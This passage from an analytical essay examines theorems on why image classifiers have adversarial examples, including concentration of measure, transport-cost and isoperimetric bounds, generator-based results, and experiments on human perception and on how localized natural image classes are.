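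A theorem of this kind guarantees that a nearby error exists but not that anyone can find it. For product spaces, *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018) gives an attack that finds such errors in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of n. The attacker goes through the entries in order, estimating how likely the finished input is to be an error, and changes an entry only if this raises the estimate by about 1/√n. The analysis works only for error regions with a probability above roughly 1/√n. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) extends the approach to much smaller regions. So at least in these spaces, we cannot count on nearby errors being too hard to find.

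### Dohmatob's theorem and its assumption

Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, makes an assumption about each class separately instead of about the whole input space. The assumption is Talagrand's transport-cost inequality. It requires a number s such that, for every distribution ν that assigns probability only where the class distribution μ does,

W₂(ν, μ) ≤ s · √(2 · KL(ν‖μ)).

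The left side, W₂, is the smallest root-mean-square distance that probability can move in turning μ into ν. On the right, KL is the relative entropy, a standard measure of how much ν differs from μ. The inequality therefore requires that the class can be turned into any similar distribution without moving much probability very far.

Let μ be the distribution of cat photographs, and let ν be the same distribution restricted to the cats that a classifier gets wrong. If it gets a share m of cats wrong, then KL(ν‖μ) is ln(1/m). The inequality limits the cost of moving all the cats onto misclassified ones. It follows that the average distance from a cat to the nearest misclassified cat is at most

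s · √(2 ln(1/m)).

Dohmatob also proves that if an attacker can make changes larger than this, the share of cats the classifier still gets right falls very quickly, like the tail of a bell curve. For the unit sphere in 500 dimensions, s is about 0.045. The formula then gives 0.14 for an error rate of 1 per cent and 0.24 for one in a million, slightly above the spheres theorem's values of 0.10 and 0.21.

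The assumption holds for Gaussian distributions, with s equal to the class's largest standard deviation in any direction. It also holds for a uniform distribution on a sphere and for the outputs of a sufficiently smooth function applied to Gaussian noise. But the theorem implies something about small changes only if s is small, and s is large for any class that varies greatly in even one direction. If a class consists of two clusters with a gap between them, no value of s satisfies the inequality.

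The theorem requires the classifier to make some errors on the class, although the paper's abstract describes the result as holding for "any classifier". Dohmatob notes that the formula gives an infinite distance for a perfect classifier.

The paper's version for l-infinity distance, in which the necessary change to each value shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, is wrong. Suppose a class is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every direction, and the classifier errs exactly when the first coordinate exceeds 2.33, which happens for 1 per cent of inputs. A typical input has a first coordinate near 0, so that coordinate must change by about 2.33 to cause an error, whatever the number of dimensions. The mistake is to assume that every point within Euclidean distance d of an error is also within l-infinity distance d/√n of one, when only the converse is true. Dohmatob's experiment with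 MNIST digits used l-infinity changes, so it does not test the part of the theorem that holds.

### Noisy copies of one photograph

These theorems require knowing how the data are distributed, which nobody knows for photographs. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, avoid the problem by considering noisy copies of a single photograph. They add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of the photograph's n values and assume that the noise does not change the correct label. The noisy copies therefore follow a Gaussian distribution, so the isoperimetric inequality applies to any classifier.

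Let m be the classifier's error rate on these copies. At least half of them lie within

−σ · Φ⁻¹(m)

of an error. The minus sign makes the result positive, because Φ⁻¹(m) is negative when m is below one half.

With σ = 0.1, the noise changes a typical value by about 25 of the 255 grey levels. For a 32 by 32 pixel colour image, the total length of the noise is about 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.5. The distances to an error are much shorter:

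| Error rate in the noise | Half of the noisy copies are at most this far from an error | Same distance spread evenly, in grey levels per value |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 | 0.6 |
| 1% | 0.23 | 1.1 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 | 1.4 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 | 2.2 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.70 | 3.2 |

If a classifier's error rate falls from 1 per cent to one in a million, the limit on this distance only roughly doubles, from 0.23 to 0.48. A change of 2.2 grey levels per value is practically invisible, especially in an image that is already noisy.

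This guarantee applies to the noisy copies, not the original photograph. The original's distance to the nearest error equals −σ · Φ⁻¹(m) if the error region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Other shapes can give very different distances. Suppose a classifier errs only on images more than 5.7 from the original, and about 1 per cent of the noisy copies are that far away. Half of the noisy copies are then within 0.17 of an error, but the original is 5.7 away from one.

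Ford and colleagues therefore measured how well a flat boundary describes five real image classifiers, three for CIFAR-10 and two for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the error rate was 1 per cent, then searched for the error nearest to the original image. Most results were close to the flat-boundary prediction. The largest deviation came from a network trained on adversarial examples, whose errors were farther away than predicted.

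They also took 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and searched for the nearest error to each copy. For all five networks, the median distance was close to the maximum that the isoperimetric inequality allows at the network's error rate in noise. A different shape of error region could therefore hardly have moved the errors farther from the noisy copies.

The prediction can still be poor for individual images. In one example, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1 per cent of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". A flat boundary would put the nearest "poodle" error at a distance of 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189. But a search for any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024, so the rate of one type of error in noise is not enough to predict how close the nearest error of any type is.

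Training results mostly support the connection between noise and adversarial examples. Training on noisy images made the networks moderately more resistant to attack, and training on adversarial examples reduced their errors on noisy images. Several published defences that other researchers had already broken did not reduce these errors. MNIST was an exception, because a network trained on adversarial examples resisted small adversarial changes better but made no fewer errors on noisy images. Ford and colleagues attribute this to the network's decision boundary, which is not close to flat.

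These results undermine the idea that only a strange boundary could explain adversarial examples. A network that fails on 1 per cent of noisy copies of a photograph will usually have an error very close to the photograph itself. The geometry links the two kinds of error, but it doesn't explain why the network disagrees with people in either case. People have no difficulty with most of the noisy copies, and Ford and colleagues describe networks as distinctly worse than people at recognising noisy images.

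### Does every learner make errors?

None of these theorems applies to a classifier that has learned exactly the right concept, because it has no error region to expand. They show that a very small mismatch with that concept is enough to put an error near most inputs. So even if most inputs have an error nearby, we cannot infer that the network disagrees with people about a large share of inputs.

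A defender of the geometric reply can answer that no learner, human or machine, has an error rate of zero. Someone who labels a million photographs will get some wrong. If photographs concentrate in the way the theorems require, most photographs are close to one that this person would mislabel. We would not normally notice, because nobody can calculate how to change a picture to exploit a particular person's mistakes, as an attacker can with a network. Errors near most inputs would then be common to all fallible learners and not a sign of alien concepts.

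This answer explains why the absence of known human adversarial examples is weak evidence that people have none. But the claim that every learner makes errors fails for some tasks, since the quadratic network learned to separate the two spheres perfectly.

Human mistakes also often differ from those in the theorems, where the error region is a fixed set of inputs that the classifier always gets wrong. A tired person may call a cat a dog and correct the mistake at a second look. If such slips are equally likely for every picture, they do not form a region that an attacker could push pictures into. A person's error region includes only the pictures they would consistently mislabel, and there may be far fewer of them.

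The most serious problem is that an error rate that is "not exactly zero" can still be extremely small. Suppose people would accept a different label for a small photograph of a cat only after a change of at least 10, which is less than half the distance between two random points in the cube. If a learner's boundary is flat and lies at that distance, noise with σ = 0.1 crosses it less than once in 10²⁰⁰⁰ attempts. The learner's error rate in noise is still not zero, because noise could by chance turn the cat into a dog, and the correct label under the theorem would still be "cat". But all of these errors are at least 10 away from the photograph.

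The noise formula can also be used to infer an error rate from a distance. If at least half of the noisy copies are more than 1 away from any image that a person would mislabel, that person's consistent error rate in the noise must be below 1 in 10²³. The rate may really be that low, because random grain almost never turns a cat into a dog. No experiment could measure such a low rate by sampling. The defender therefore needs evidence that people's consistent errors are much more common than this, and the fact that nobody is perfect is not enough to show it.

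We already know that networks make these errors often. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noisy images and then tested it on new images with noise of σ = 0.15. It classified 99.9 per cent of the training images correctly but misclassified 22.5 per cent of the new ones, far more than the small share that any learner might get wrong.

The argument that humans make errors too therefore works only if those errors are also frequent enough, and of the right kind, that most images lie close to one. To show that even a learner with exactly human concepts would be vulnerable, the geometric reply needs theorems that do not assume the learner makes errors.

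## Theorems for every classifier, including a correct one

Another group of theorems makes no assumption about errors. They apply to every way of dividing the input space into labelled regions, including the correct one.

### Two hemispheres

The simplest case is the sphere example by Bastounis and colleagues. A point belongs to class A if its first coordinate is positive and to class B otherwise, so the equator is the boundary between the classes. In 3,072 dimensions, about 99.4 per cent of the points lie within 0.05 of the equator. Take a point whose first coordinate is 0.02. Moving it by slightly more than 0.02 makes that coordinate negative, and a classifier that follows the true rule switches from A to B.

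Bastounis and colleagues extend this "by continuity" to every accurate classifier, and the isoperimetric inequality makes the extension precise. A classifier that labels 99 per cent of the points correctly assigns each label to at least 49 per cent of the sphere. Nearly every point is therefore within 0.05 of both labels' regions, whatever the shape of the boundary.

But the push that changes the classifier's answer to B also makes B the correct answer, so the classifier is correct both before and after the push. A classifier that still answered A would be wrong. The true rule is vulnerable only in the sense that a push can change its answer.

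### A proof for any division of the cube

Shafahi and colleagues prove a similar result for the cube of possible images, with any number of classes. The images of each class follow their own probability distribution, and U is the highest density of that distribution relative to the uniform one. U is 1 if the class is spread evenly over the whole cube, 2 if it is spread evenly over half of it and 10 if it is spread evenly over a tenth. The proof concerns one class, say cats, and has five steps:

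1. Let R be the set of all points that the classifier labels "cat", and suppose that R fills at most half of the cube. At most one label can fill more than half, so this holds for every other label.
2. The rest of the cube, where the classifier gives some other label, then fills at least half.
3. Expand this remainder by ε. By the isoperimetric bound for the cube, the expansion misses at most exp(−πε²)/(2πε) of the volume.
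4. The points it misses form the safe set. The classifier labels them "cat", and no point within ε of them has another label.
5. A random cat image falls in the safe set with a probability of at most U times the volume of that set.

So with a probability of at least

1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε),

a random cat image either already has the wrong label or lies within an l2 distance of ε of a point that the classifier does not label "cat". The theorem for the sphere has the same proof, with the sphere's isoperimetric bound in step 3.

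These steps don't depend on how the classifier works, how often it is right, or what the correct label of the changed image is. Shafahi and colleagues use the corrupted-instance definition, which compares the new answer with the class of the original image.

With U = 1 and ε = 1, the formula gives 99.3 per cent. No classifier can be fully correct when U = 1 for every class, because each class would be spread over the whole cube and the classes would overlap. Two classes that each fill half of the cube evenly have U = 2, and the formula gives 98.6 per cent. With more classes U rises, but each region is smaller and has more of the other labels around it. A calculation that accounts for the size of the regions shows that, if no label covers more than half of the cube, at least 98.8 per cent of evenly spread images lie within a distance of 1 of a differently labelled point. With ten labels of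 equal size, the share is at least 99.9 per cent.

A companion theorem covers attacks that change only a few of an image's values, each by any amount. If the attacker may change k of the n values, the probability is at least 1 − 2U · exp(−k²/n). For two evenly spread classes of 224 by 224 pixel colour images, changing about 950 of the 150,528 values is enough for 99 per cent of images.

Shafahi and colleagues also ask when a class must contain at least one vulnerable image. The volume condition is extremely weak, since for ε = 10 the class need only fill about 2 parts in 10¹³⁷ of the cube. But one vulnerable image is unsurprising, because any concept with a border has borderline cases, such as photographs that are hard to classify. The geometric reply works only if nearly all images are close to a border.

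An attacker may also want a particular wrong answer, such as "truck", and the region for that label may be much smaller than half of the cube. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended the theorem to this case in 2026. They first expand the target region until it fills half of the cube, which takes a distance of at most √(ln(1/V)/π) if the region has volume V, and then expand it further as before. For a region that fills a tenth of the cube, the extra distance is only about 0.86 in any number of dimensions. Distances between random images grow in proportion to √n, so the extra distance becomes negligible by comparison as n grows. In their experiments on three image collections, targeted attacks needed larger changes than untargeted ones, but the difference shrank as resolution rose. The theorem assumes that each region's share of the cube stays above a fixed minimum and that U does not grow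 with n. For a correct classifier, the theorem implies that almost every cat image lies close to an image correctly labeled "truck", and to one from every other class.

### Images made by a generator

Real photographs do not fill the cube evenly. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) instead assumes that the data come from a generative model, a program that draws a list z of d random numbers from a Gaussian distribution and turns it into a realistic image g(z). The space of these lists is called the latent space, and its dimension d can be far smaller than the number of pixel values.

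Their main condition is that g is smooth, so that nearby lists give nearby images. In the simplest version, two lists at a distance t give images at most L·t apart, for some constant L. The proof applies the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality in the latent space and then uses this condition to convert the result into distances between images. If no label covers more than half of the images, the share that lie within η of a differently labelled image is at least

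1 − √(π/2) · exp(−(η/L)²/2).

At η = 2L, the formula gives 83 per cent. The more exact expression it is derived from gives 95 per cent for two classes of equal size.

Whether 2L is a short distance depends on the number of latent dimensions, d. A typical list z has length √d. If L is 1 and the images are scaled to the same typical length, 2L is 20 per cent of an image's length for d = 100 and 2 per cent for d = 10,000.

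The theorem also covers more images when there are more labels. At η = L, it covers 68 per cent of images with two equal classes, 89 per cent with ten and 98 per cent with a thousand. These are minimums, which a classifier attains only if its boundary is flat in the latent space. Fawzi and colleagues contrast this with a classifier that assigns labels in a chessboard pattern across the latent space. With d = 100, a latent step of 0.05 can change the label of over 99 per cent of points under the chessboard pattern, but only 4 per cent when a single flat boundary runs through the middle.

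In this theorem the altered image is an output of the generator, so it is as realistic as the original and as likely to have a clear correct label.

Fawzi and colleagues compared the theorem's limit with real classifiers. They trained a generator with d = 100 on photographs of house numbers (the SVHN collection) and another on CIFAR-10, and estimated how smooth each generator was. The table below gives the distance within which the label changes for a quarter of the images, as a percentage of an image's typical length. The theorem's limit is the largest value any classifier could have.

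| Images and network | Error rate | Theorem's limit | Measured, altered image from the generator | Measured, any altered image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, LeNet | 11% | 36% | 3.3% | 0.39% |
| House numbers, ResNet-18 | 4.8% | 36% | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| House numbers, ResNet-101 | 4.2% | 36% | 3.1% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 5.5% | 10% | 0.48% | 0.023% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 3.9% | 10% | 0.59% | 0.020% |
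| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet trained on adversarial examples | 16.0% | 10% | 0.83% | 0.20% |

Perturbations about 500 times smaller than the limit change the standard Wide ResNet's answer. Part of this gap may come from the smoothness estimate, which Fawzi and colleagues consider conservative. When they measured distances in the latent space, where the limit doesn't depend on smoothness, it was only about two to six times the measured values.

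Another of their theorems shows that some of the fragility is avoidable. Any classifier can be modified to first replace an image with the nearest image the generator can produce and then label that one. Its answers on generated images stay the same, and its robustness to arbitrary changes becomes at least half of its robustness to changes that stay within the generator's output. For the two standard CIFAR-10 networks, that fraction is only one-twentieth to one-thirtieth. This part of their fragility is therefore not an inevitable result of the data distribution, at least if the generator describes that distribution well.

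### The correct label changes too

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues say the theorem by Shafahi's group avoids a limitation of the error-based theorems because it covers perfect classifiers. This is true if any small change that alters the classifier's answer counts as an adversarial example. But as with the hemispheres, any change that alters a perfect classifier's answer also alters the correct label, so the theorem cannot produce a case like the panda, whose correct label stays the same. For a perfect classifier, the theorem implies that the concepts themselves are finely interleaved, so that a cat picture is usually a tiny change away from a picture that really shows something else.

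To explain why one adversarial example often fools several networks, Fawzi and colleagues prove that if two classifiers disagree on only a small share of images, then most images have a single small change that alters both classifiers' answers. The theorem also applies when one classifier is a network and the other is human labelling. Suppose the two disagree on 5 per cent of generated images, and no label covers more than 45 per cent of them. Then for at least 88 per cent of images, a single change of at most 3L would alter both the network's answer and the human label. If 3L were too small to see, people would often give different labels to pictures that look the same to them.

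### Taking people as the classifier

The theorems also apply to human labelling. Let f(x) be the label that most people would give picture x if they could look at it for as long as they liked. This f divides the cube into regions, as any classifier does. The theorems therefore predict how far a typical picture is from one that people would label differently, and we can compare that prediction with how people behave.

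For colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, the cube theorem implies that if images were spread evenly over the cube and no label covered more than half of it, about 99 per cent of them would lie within an l2 distance of 1 of an image that people label differently. Spread evenly over all 150,528 values, a change of this length is about 0.66 of a grey level per value. In an 8-bit file, it corresponds to changing 43 per cent of the values by one grey level, the smallest step the file can record.

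People would see only static in nearly every image in the cube. If they may answer "nothing recognisable", that label covers far more than half of the space, so the theorem does not apply to it. The theorem still applies to the other labels, since the region that people label "cat" certainly fills less than half. Shafahi and colleagues discuss a "don't know" answer as a possible way for classifiers to escape the theorem, but note that an attacker could still push images into that class. For human labelling, this would mean that an invisible change could make a cat unrecognisable, which is no more plausible than turning it into a dog.

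Fawzi and colleagues applied the same reasoning to their own theorem. They write that if a smooth generator with a high-dimensional latent space produced natural images, small changes would fool people too, in any task of classifying those images. If people are robust, then no such generator produces natural images. They add that their generators with 100 latent dimensions do not contradict human robustness, because the resulting limits on robustness are large.

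The generator theorem is therefore a weak defence of networks. With d = 100, it is compatible with how people see, but its limit for CIFAR-10 is 10 per cent of an image's length, which doesn't explain why standard networks fail at about 0.02 per cent. With a much larger d and equally smooth images, it would predict failures at smaller distances for both people and networks.

### How large a change alters human judgements

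Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, measured how 119 people responded to small, well-chosen changes to photographs. Each photograph was 224 by 224 pixels and showed one of nine kinds of animal, such as dogs, frogs or crabs. Nobody can compute the best attack on a person, so the researchers used neural networks as guides. They searched for the change of a given l2 length that would most disturb a guide network's answer, then showed people the altered picture for a fifth of a second and asked which of the nine animals it showed.

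When the guide was a standard network, changes designed to fool it had almost no effect on people. Guides made more robust by training on adversarial examples were far more effective. With the best guide, changes of length 30 led people to choose a category other than the original about 90 per cent of the time. When the researchers aimed for a particular animal, people chose it about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for guessing.

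The supplement to the published version, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, reports two further checks. Random changes of length 30 raised people's error rate only from 11.6 to 13.4 per cent. Guided changes of length 20 had about the same effect whether people saw the picture for a tenth of a second or for eight tenths, so the effect does not come merely from too little viewing time.

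The next table sets these sizes beside the theorem's prediction.

| l2 length of the change | Average per value, in grey levels | What happens at this length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | The theorem predicts a different human label near about 99% of evenly spread images |
| 9 | 5.9 | With the best guide, people choose a prescribed animal more than 10% of the time |
| 30, random | 20 | People make almost no more errors than on unaltered pictures |
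| 30, guided | 20 | About 90% of answers differ from the original category |
| 130 | 85 | Typical distance between two photographs |

People's judgements are less stable than many researchers had assumed. A change less than a quarter the size of the typical distance between two photographs can make most viewers see a photograph of a dog as a bird. Like networks, people tolerate random changes far better than well-chosen ones.

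But the changes that altered most answers were 30 times longer than the theorem predicts for evenly spread images, and a change that averages 20 grey levels is easy to see when the two pictures are side by side. In successful cases, people recognised the new animal in the altered picture, so the label they would give had changed, as the theorem requires for a correct classifier.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, found that subtle changes designed for networks also affect human choices. Google DeepMind's summary of this work (2024) explains that the changes bias people towards the machine's answer, although people still see the original class clearly. This slight bias in a forced choice is not the change of label that the theorem predicts.

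Standard networks, by contrast, behave much as the theorem predicts. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, the same design as the guides in the human experiment, to recognise 30 kinds of food in photographs of 256 by 256 pixels. Their reported figures imply that a change of length 0.64 or less was enough to fool it on 90 per cent of the pictures it had classified correctly, and the theorem's distance is about 1. But the theorem applies to every classifier, including people, so if its conditions held at this scale, people's answers would be equally unstable. Because they are not, the agreement with networks must have some other cause, and it does not confirm the geometric reply.

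### Which premise must give way

The theorem's only assumption open to question is that each class is spread widely enough for U to be small. The isoperimetric inequality is proved, and the region that people label "cat" certainly fills less than half of the cube.

We can use the stability of human labels to calculate a minimum for U. Suppose at least half of all cat photographs have nothing within a distance of 5 that people would label differently. The safe set then contains at least half of the class, so by the formula U must be at least 2 × 10³⁵. If images as a whole were spread evenly over the cube, U could be that large for every class only if people had at least that many categories. They have fewer, so cat photographs must be crowded into a tiny part of the cube.

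The geometric reply therefore fails at its second premise, that natural images form a space of the kind the theorems describe. For the generator theorem, either the smoothness assumption or the high-dimension assumption must be false. Fawzi and colleagues suggest that realistic models of images may need fewer latent dimensions or abrupt jumps, for example a separate generating function for each class.

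### Could people be just as fragile?

A defender can still reject the claim that human perception is stable. Nobody has searched a human visual system as directly as attackers search a network, so perhaps nearly every photograph has a tiny change that would make people see something else.

The existing experiments cannot rule this out. Gaziv and colleagues stress that their guides are imperfect models of human vision and may miss many effective changes. Their results are therefore upper limits on the distance at which people change their minds, and better guides have already lowered them. Changes guided by standard networks failed to steer people towards a chosen animal at lengths up to 30, whereas those from the best robust guide passed the 10 per cent mark at a length of only about 9.

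Reznik and colleagues give further reason to think that the networks used as guides are imperfect. They point out that a change designed on a network can carry over to people even if the network's category boundaries are only partly similar to theirs. They also tested 17 robust networks not used to create the test images. On average, these networks agreed with a person's choice 67.3 per cent of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3 per cent of the time. A guide with boundaries closer to the human ones might well lead to smaller changes that alter people's choices.

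The closest experiment so far to a direct search was done on monkeys by Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*. They recorded from the inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the main pathway for recognising objects. On the first day, they measured the responses of about ten recording sites to natural images. Overnight they fitted a network model to these responses and used it to design changes to new images. They showed the changed images to the same animal the next day.

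The researchers could barely see the changes, but one targeted site, which produced between 54 and 294 spikes per second for ordinary images, averaged 514 for the altered ones. Nearby sites changed much less. So a primate's visual system can react strongly to changes that a person barely notices, which makes the defender's suggestion more credible than it would be from human behaviour alone. But the experiment measured activity at a few sites, not what the monkeys took the pictures to show. The model also predicted larger effects than the neurons produced, and the brain may combine signals from many other neurons before it assigns a category.

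The robust guides give a rough idea of how much a direct search would shorten the distances. Gaziv and colleagues tested their changes on other networks of the same type, trained from a different random start and unseen by the search. For robust networks, these changes worked nearly as well as on the guide itself, so searching the unseen networks directly would have gained little. People needed changes about twice as long as these networks did. If human vision resembles a robust network in how well changes transfer to it, a direct search would shorten the distances somewhat, but not by a factor of 30. If it resembles a standard network, to which changes transfer less well, the reduction could be much larger. Nobody knows which it resembles more, but the theorem's prediction for evenly spread images requires a very large reduction.

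A successful search would also not show that people have adversarial examples like GoogLeNet's. Suppose researchers found, for nearly every photograph of a cat, a change of less than one grey level per value that made people reliably answer "dog". Anyone who reliably labels two pictures differently can tell them apart, so this change would be visible to people, unlike the change to the panda. They would see a cat in one picture and a dog in the other. By the standard of human labelling, the correct label would have changed, and a network with human concepts would have to change its answer at the same point.

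Such a discovery would rescue the claim that natural images lie close to the borders between human concepts. We would then expect even a network with exactly human concepts to change its answers after tiny changes to an image, so this sensitivity alone would not be evidence that a network's concepts differ from ours. But a network with human concepts would still not make GoogLeNet's mistake of answering "gibbon".

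## Whether natural images meet the assumptions

The stability of human labels is only indirect evidence that photographs are concentrated in a tiny part of the cube of possible images. Researchers have also examined the images themselves.

### How quickly the guarantee fades

In the cube theorem, the share of a class that can be safe from changes of length ε is at most U · exp(−πε²)/(2πε), where U is the highest density of the class relative to a uniform distribution. At ε = 1, this bound is 0.0069 · U, which reaches 1 when U is about 145. For larger U, the theorem guarantees nothing at this distance.

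In high dimensions, a class with U = 145 is barely concentrated. Suppose a class of 32 by 32 pixel colour images covers the cube evenly, except that no pixel value comes within a quarter of a grey level of its minimum or maximum. The class then fills a smaller cube with sides of length 0.998 and a volume of 0.998³⁰⁷², or about 1/470, so U is about 470 and the guarantee at ε = 1 is void.

But the images are hardly any safer. Stretching the smaller cube to full size increases distances by only 0.2 per cent and brings U back to 1. The theorem then applies again, as long as the classifier assigns the class's label to at most half of the smaller cube. In that case, at least 99.3 per cent of the images either already have the wrong label or lie within 0.998 of a differently labelled image.

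The gap can be much larger. If every value stays in the middle half of the brightness range, U is about 10⁹²⁵. The original formula then guarantees nothing for distances below about 26, which is more than the distance of 22.6 between two random points in the cube. After stretching, a distance of 0.5 gives the 99.3 per cent guarantee. A bound that guarantees nothing therefore does not prove that a class is robust, because U describes the class relative to the whole cube, while the robustness of the class depends on how the labels divide the region where images occur.

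### Enlarged digits

Shafahi and colleagues tested whether extra dimensions alone make images easier to attack. They replaced each pixel in the 28 by 28 pixel MNIST digits with a b by b block of identical pixels. With b = 2, a digit has 3,136 values instead of 784 but shows the same picture.

They proved that enlargement multiplies the limits on robustness by exactly b. Suppose that, for every classifier of the original digits, at least a share p of a class is vulnerable to changes of length ε. Then for every classifier of the enlarged digits, at least the same share is vulnerable to changes of length bε. The converse also holds. The proof turns each kind of classifier into the other:

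1. Any classifier of large digits can also classify small ones if you enlarge them first. A change of length ε to the small digit becomes a change of length bε to the large one. The combined classifier is vulnerable on a share p by assumption, so the large-digit classifier must be vulnerable to changes of length bε.
2. Any classifier of small digits can also classify large ones if you first average each block back into one pixel. A change of length bε shrinks to at most ε, so the combined classifier can fail only where the small-digit classifier fails.

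Distances between digits also grow by a factor of b, so the limits stay the same in proportion.

Not all trained networks followed this pattern. Networks with ordinary training were much easier to fool when the digits were larger. Shafahi and colleagues blame the training, since the theorem rules out the images as the cause. Networks trained on adversarial examples could withstand changes twice as long when the digits were twice as wide, as the theorem predicts for the best possible classifiers.

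They then compared the 56 by 56 pixel digits with CIFAR-10, which also has ten classes and almost the same number of values per image (3,072). The CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool, with or without training on adversarial examples. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the data distribution matters more than the number of dimensions. Neighbouring pixels in a digit are usually alike, so digits lie closer together than photographs and should have a larger U.

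The evidence that U explains the difference is indirect, because U was not measured for either collection and photographs are harder to classify for other reasons too. For the enlarged digits, U is infinite, because the set of images made of blocks of identical pixels has zero volume in the larger cube. The cube theorem therefore gives no bound for them at any distance, even though they are exactly as hard to protect as the originals when distances are scaled to image size.

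### What a robust classifier requires

In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) ask what the data must be like for a robust classifier to exist. They scale the images to fit inside a ball of radius 1 and assume that no image lies close to the ball's edge. They call a class "concentrated" if nearly all its probability lies in a set whose volume is at most C · exp(−εn), for some constant C. Later authors call such a class "localized" to avoid confusion with concentration of measure.

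Their first theorem shows that localization is necessary. Suppose we shrink the region that a classifier labels "cat" to the points at least ε from its boundary. If the classifier resists changes of length ε on nearly all cat images, nearly all of them must lie in the shrunken region. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality, which gives the least volume a set can gain when it expands in every direction, implies that this region has at most (1 − ε)ⁿ times the volume of the ball. For n = 3,072 and ε = 0.01, this is about 4 parts in 10¹⁴. The fraction is so small because, in that many dimensions, almost all of a ball's volume lies in the outermost 1 per cent of its radius.

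Localization alone is a weak condition. The cube of possible images fills less than 1 part in 10⁹⁰⁰ of the ball around it, so even a class that covers the whole cube evenly can count as localized under Pal and colleagues' scaling. Two localized classes could also occupy the same small set, and then no classifier could distinguish them.

The second theorem also assumes that the classes are mostly separated. Each class must have a set that contains all but a share δ of its images, and at most a share γ of its images may lie within 2ε of another class's set. Under these conditions, there is a classifier that can be fooled by changes of length ε on at most a share δ + γ of images. It labels a point "cat" if the point is within ε of the cat set and not within ε of any other set. If an image lies in the cat set and is more than 2ε from every other set, a change of length ε leaves it within ε of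 the cat set and more than ε from the others. The image therefore keeps its label, regardless of the sets' volumes.

Pal and colleagues describe an example on the sphere where the earlier impossibility theorem gives no useful bound. Points in the first class have distances from a point P that are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. Their density has no upper limit at P, so U is infinite for this class. The second class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. A boundary at distance 0.1 from P separates the classes perfectly. A change of length 0.01 can push only a tenth of the first class across it, and almost none of the second, since nearly all of the sphere is much farther from P.

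In another example, each class lies close to a flat subspace. Each point is a list of n numbers between −1 and 1. In the first class, the first number is almost zero and the rest vary freely. In the second class, the second number is almost zero instead. A classifier can tell the classes apart by checking which of these two numbers is close to zero, and it can fail only when both are. Pal and colleagues show that changes of length ε fool this classifier on at most slightly more than a fraction 2ε of points, however large n is. This is about 2 per cent for ε = 0.01.

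So a class can vary freely in all but one dimension and still allow a robust classifier, if the permitted changes are small enough. The classifier is not robust to larger changes, because every point of one class is within about 1 of the other class. That distance is small compared with the distance between random points in this space, which is about 45 when n = 3,072. Whether a robust classifier exists therefore depends on the size of the changes as well as the shape of the data.

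Pal and colleagues argue that natural images are separated because a small change to a photograph of a dog does not make people see a cat. In the slides for the paper, they call impossibility results "vacuous for natural data-distributions". This is correct if it means that the theorems guarantee nothing about such data, but the smaller cube shows that data to which the theorems guarantee nothing may or may not be robust.

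### Localization in real images

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured localization directly in three collections: VegSeed, with 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed; Food-30, with 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes; and ResynthDB, with 17,411 AI-made images that a classifier must sort by which of ten generators produced them. They shrank large originals to several sizes, so the larger versions contain real extra detail, unlike the enlarged digits.

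For each class, they found the directions in which its images vary and fitted a box along those directions around all its images. They wrote the volume of the box as exp(−λn), where λ is the localization rate. The box has the same volume as a cube with sides of length exp(−λ), so if λ is zero, it has the same volume as the whole cube. The table gives the average rate for the classes in each collection and the rate for a box around the whole collection.

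| Collection | Box around | 32 × 32 | 48 × 48 | 64 × 64 | 96 × 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | one class | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| VegSeed | all images | 0.43 | 0.90 | 1.35 | 2.31 |
| Food-30 | one class | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| Food-30 | all images | 0.65 | 0.96 | 1.26 | 1.86 |
| ResynthDB | one class | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |
| ResynthDB | all images | 1.17 | 1.53 | 1.87 | 2.46 |

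The rates rise with resolution, so the volume of a class shrinks faster than exponentially as the number of values grows. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues put these rates into the cube theorem and found that it guarantees nothing for realistic attacks.

For VegSeed at 64 by 64 pixels, n is 12,288 and λ is 1.82. The box has the volume of a cube with sides of only 0.16, and U is at least about 10⁹⁷⁰⁰. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measure changes by their mean square, ε²/n. The theorem guarantees something only if π times the mean squared change exceeds λ, which here requires a mean squared change above about 0.58. Two images of random noise differ by only 0.17 on this measure, and no change to a uniform mid-grey picture can exceed 0.25. Typical attacks in the study needed a mean squared change between 0.000001 and 0.0001.

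Much of this crowding is common to all the classes, as with the smaller cube, and stretching the space could undo that part. This would not be enough to make the theorem apply, because each class is also localized within its own collection. For VegSeed, the difference between the class rate and the collection rate grows from 0.37 at 32 by 32 pixels to 0.47 at 64 by 64 and 0.60 at 96 by 96. At 64 by 64, the box around a typical class has about 1 part in 10²⁵⁰⁰ of the volume of the box around the collection.

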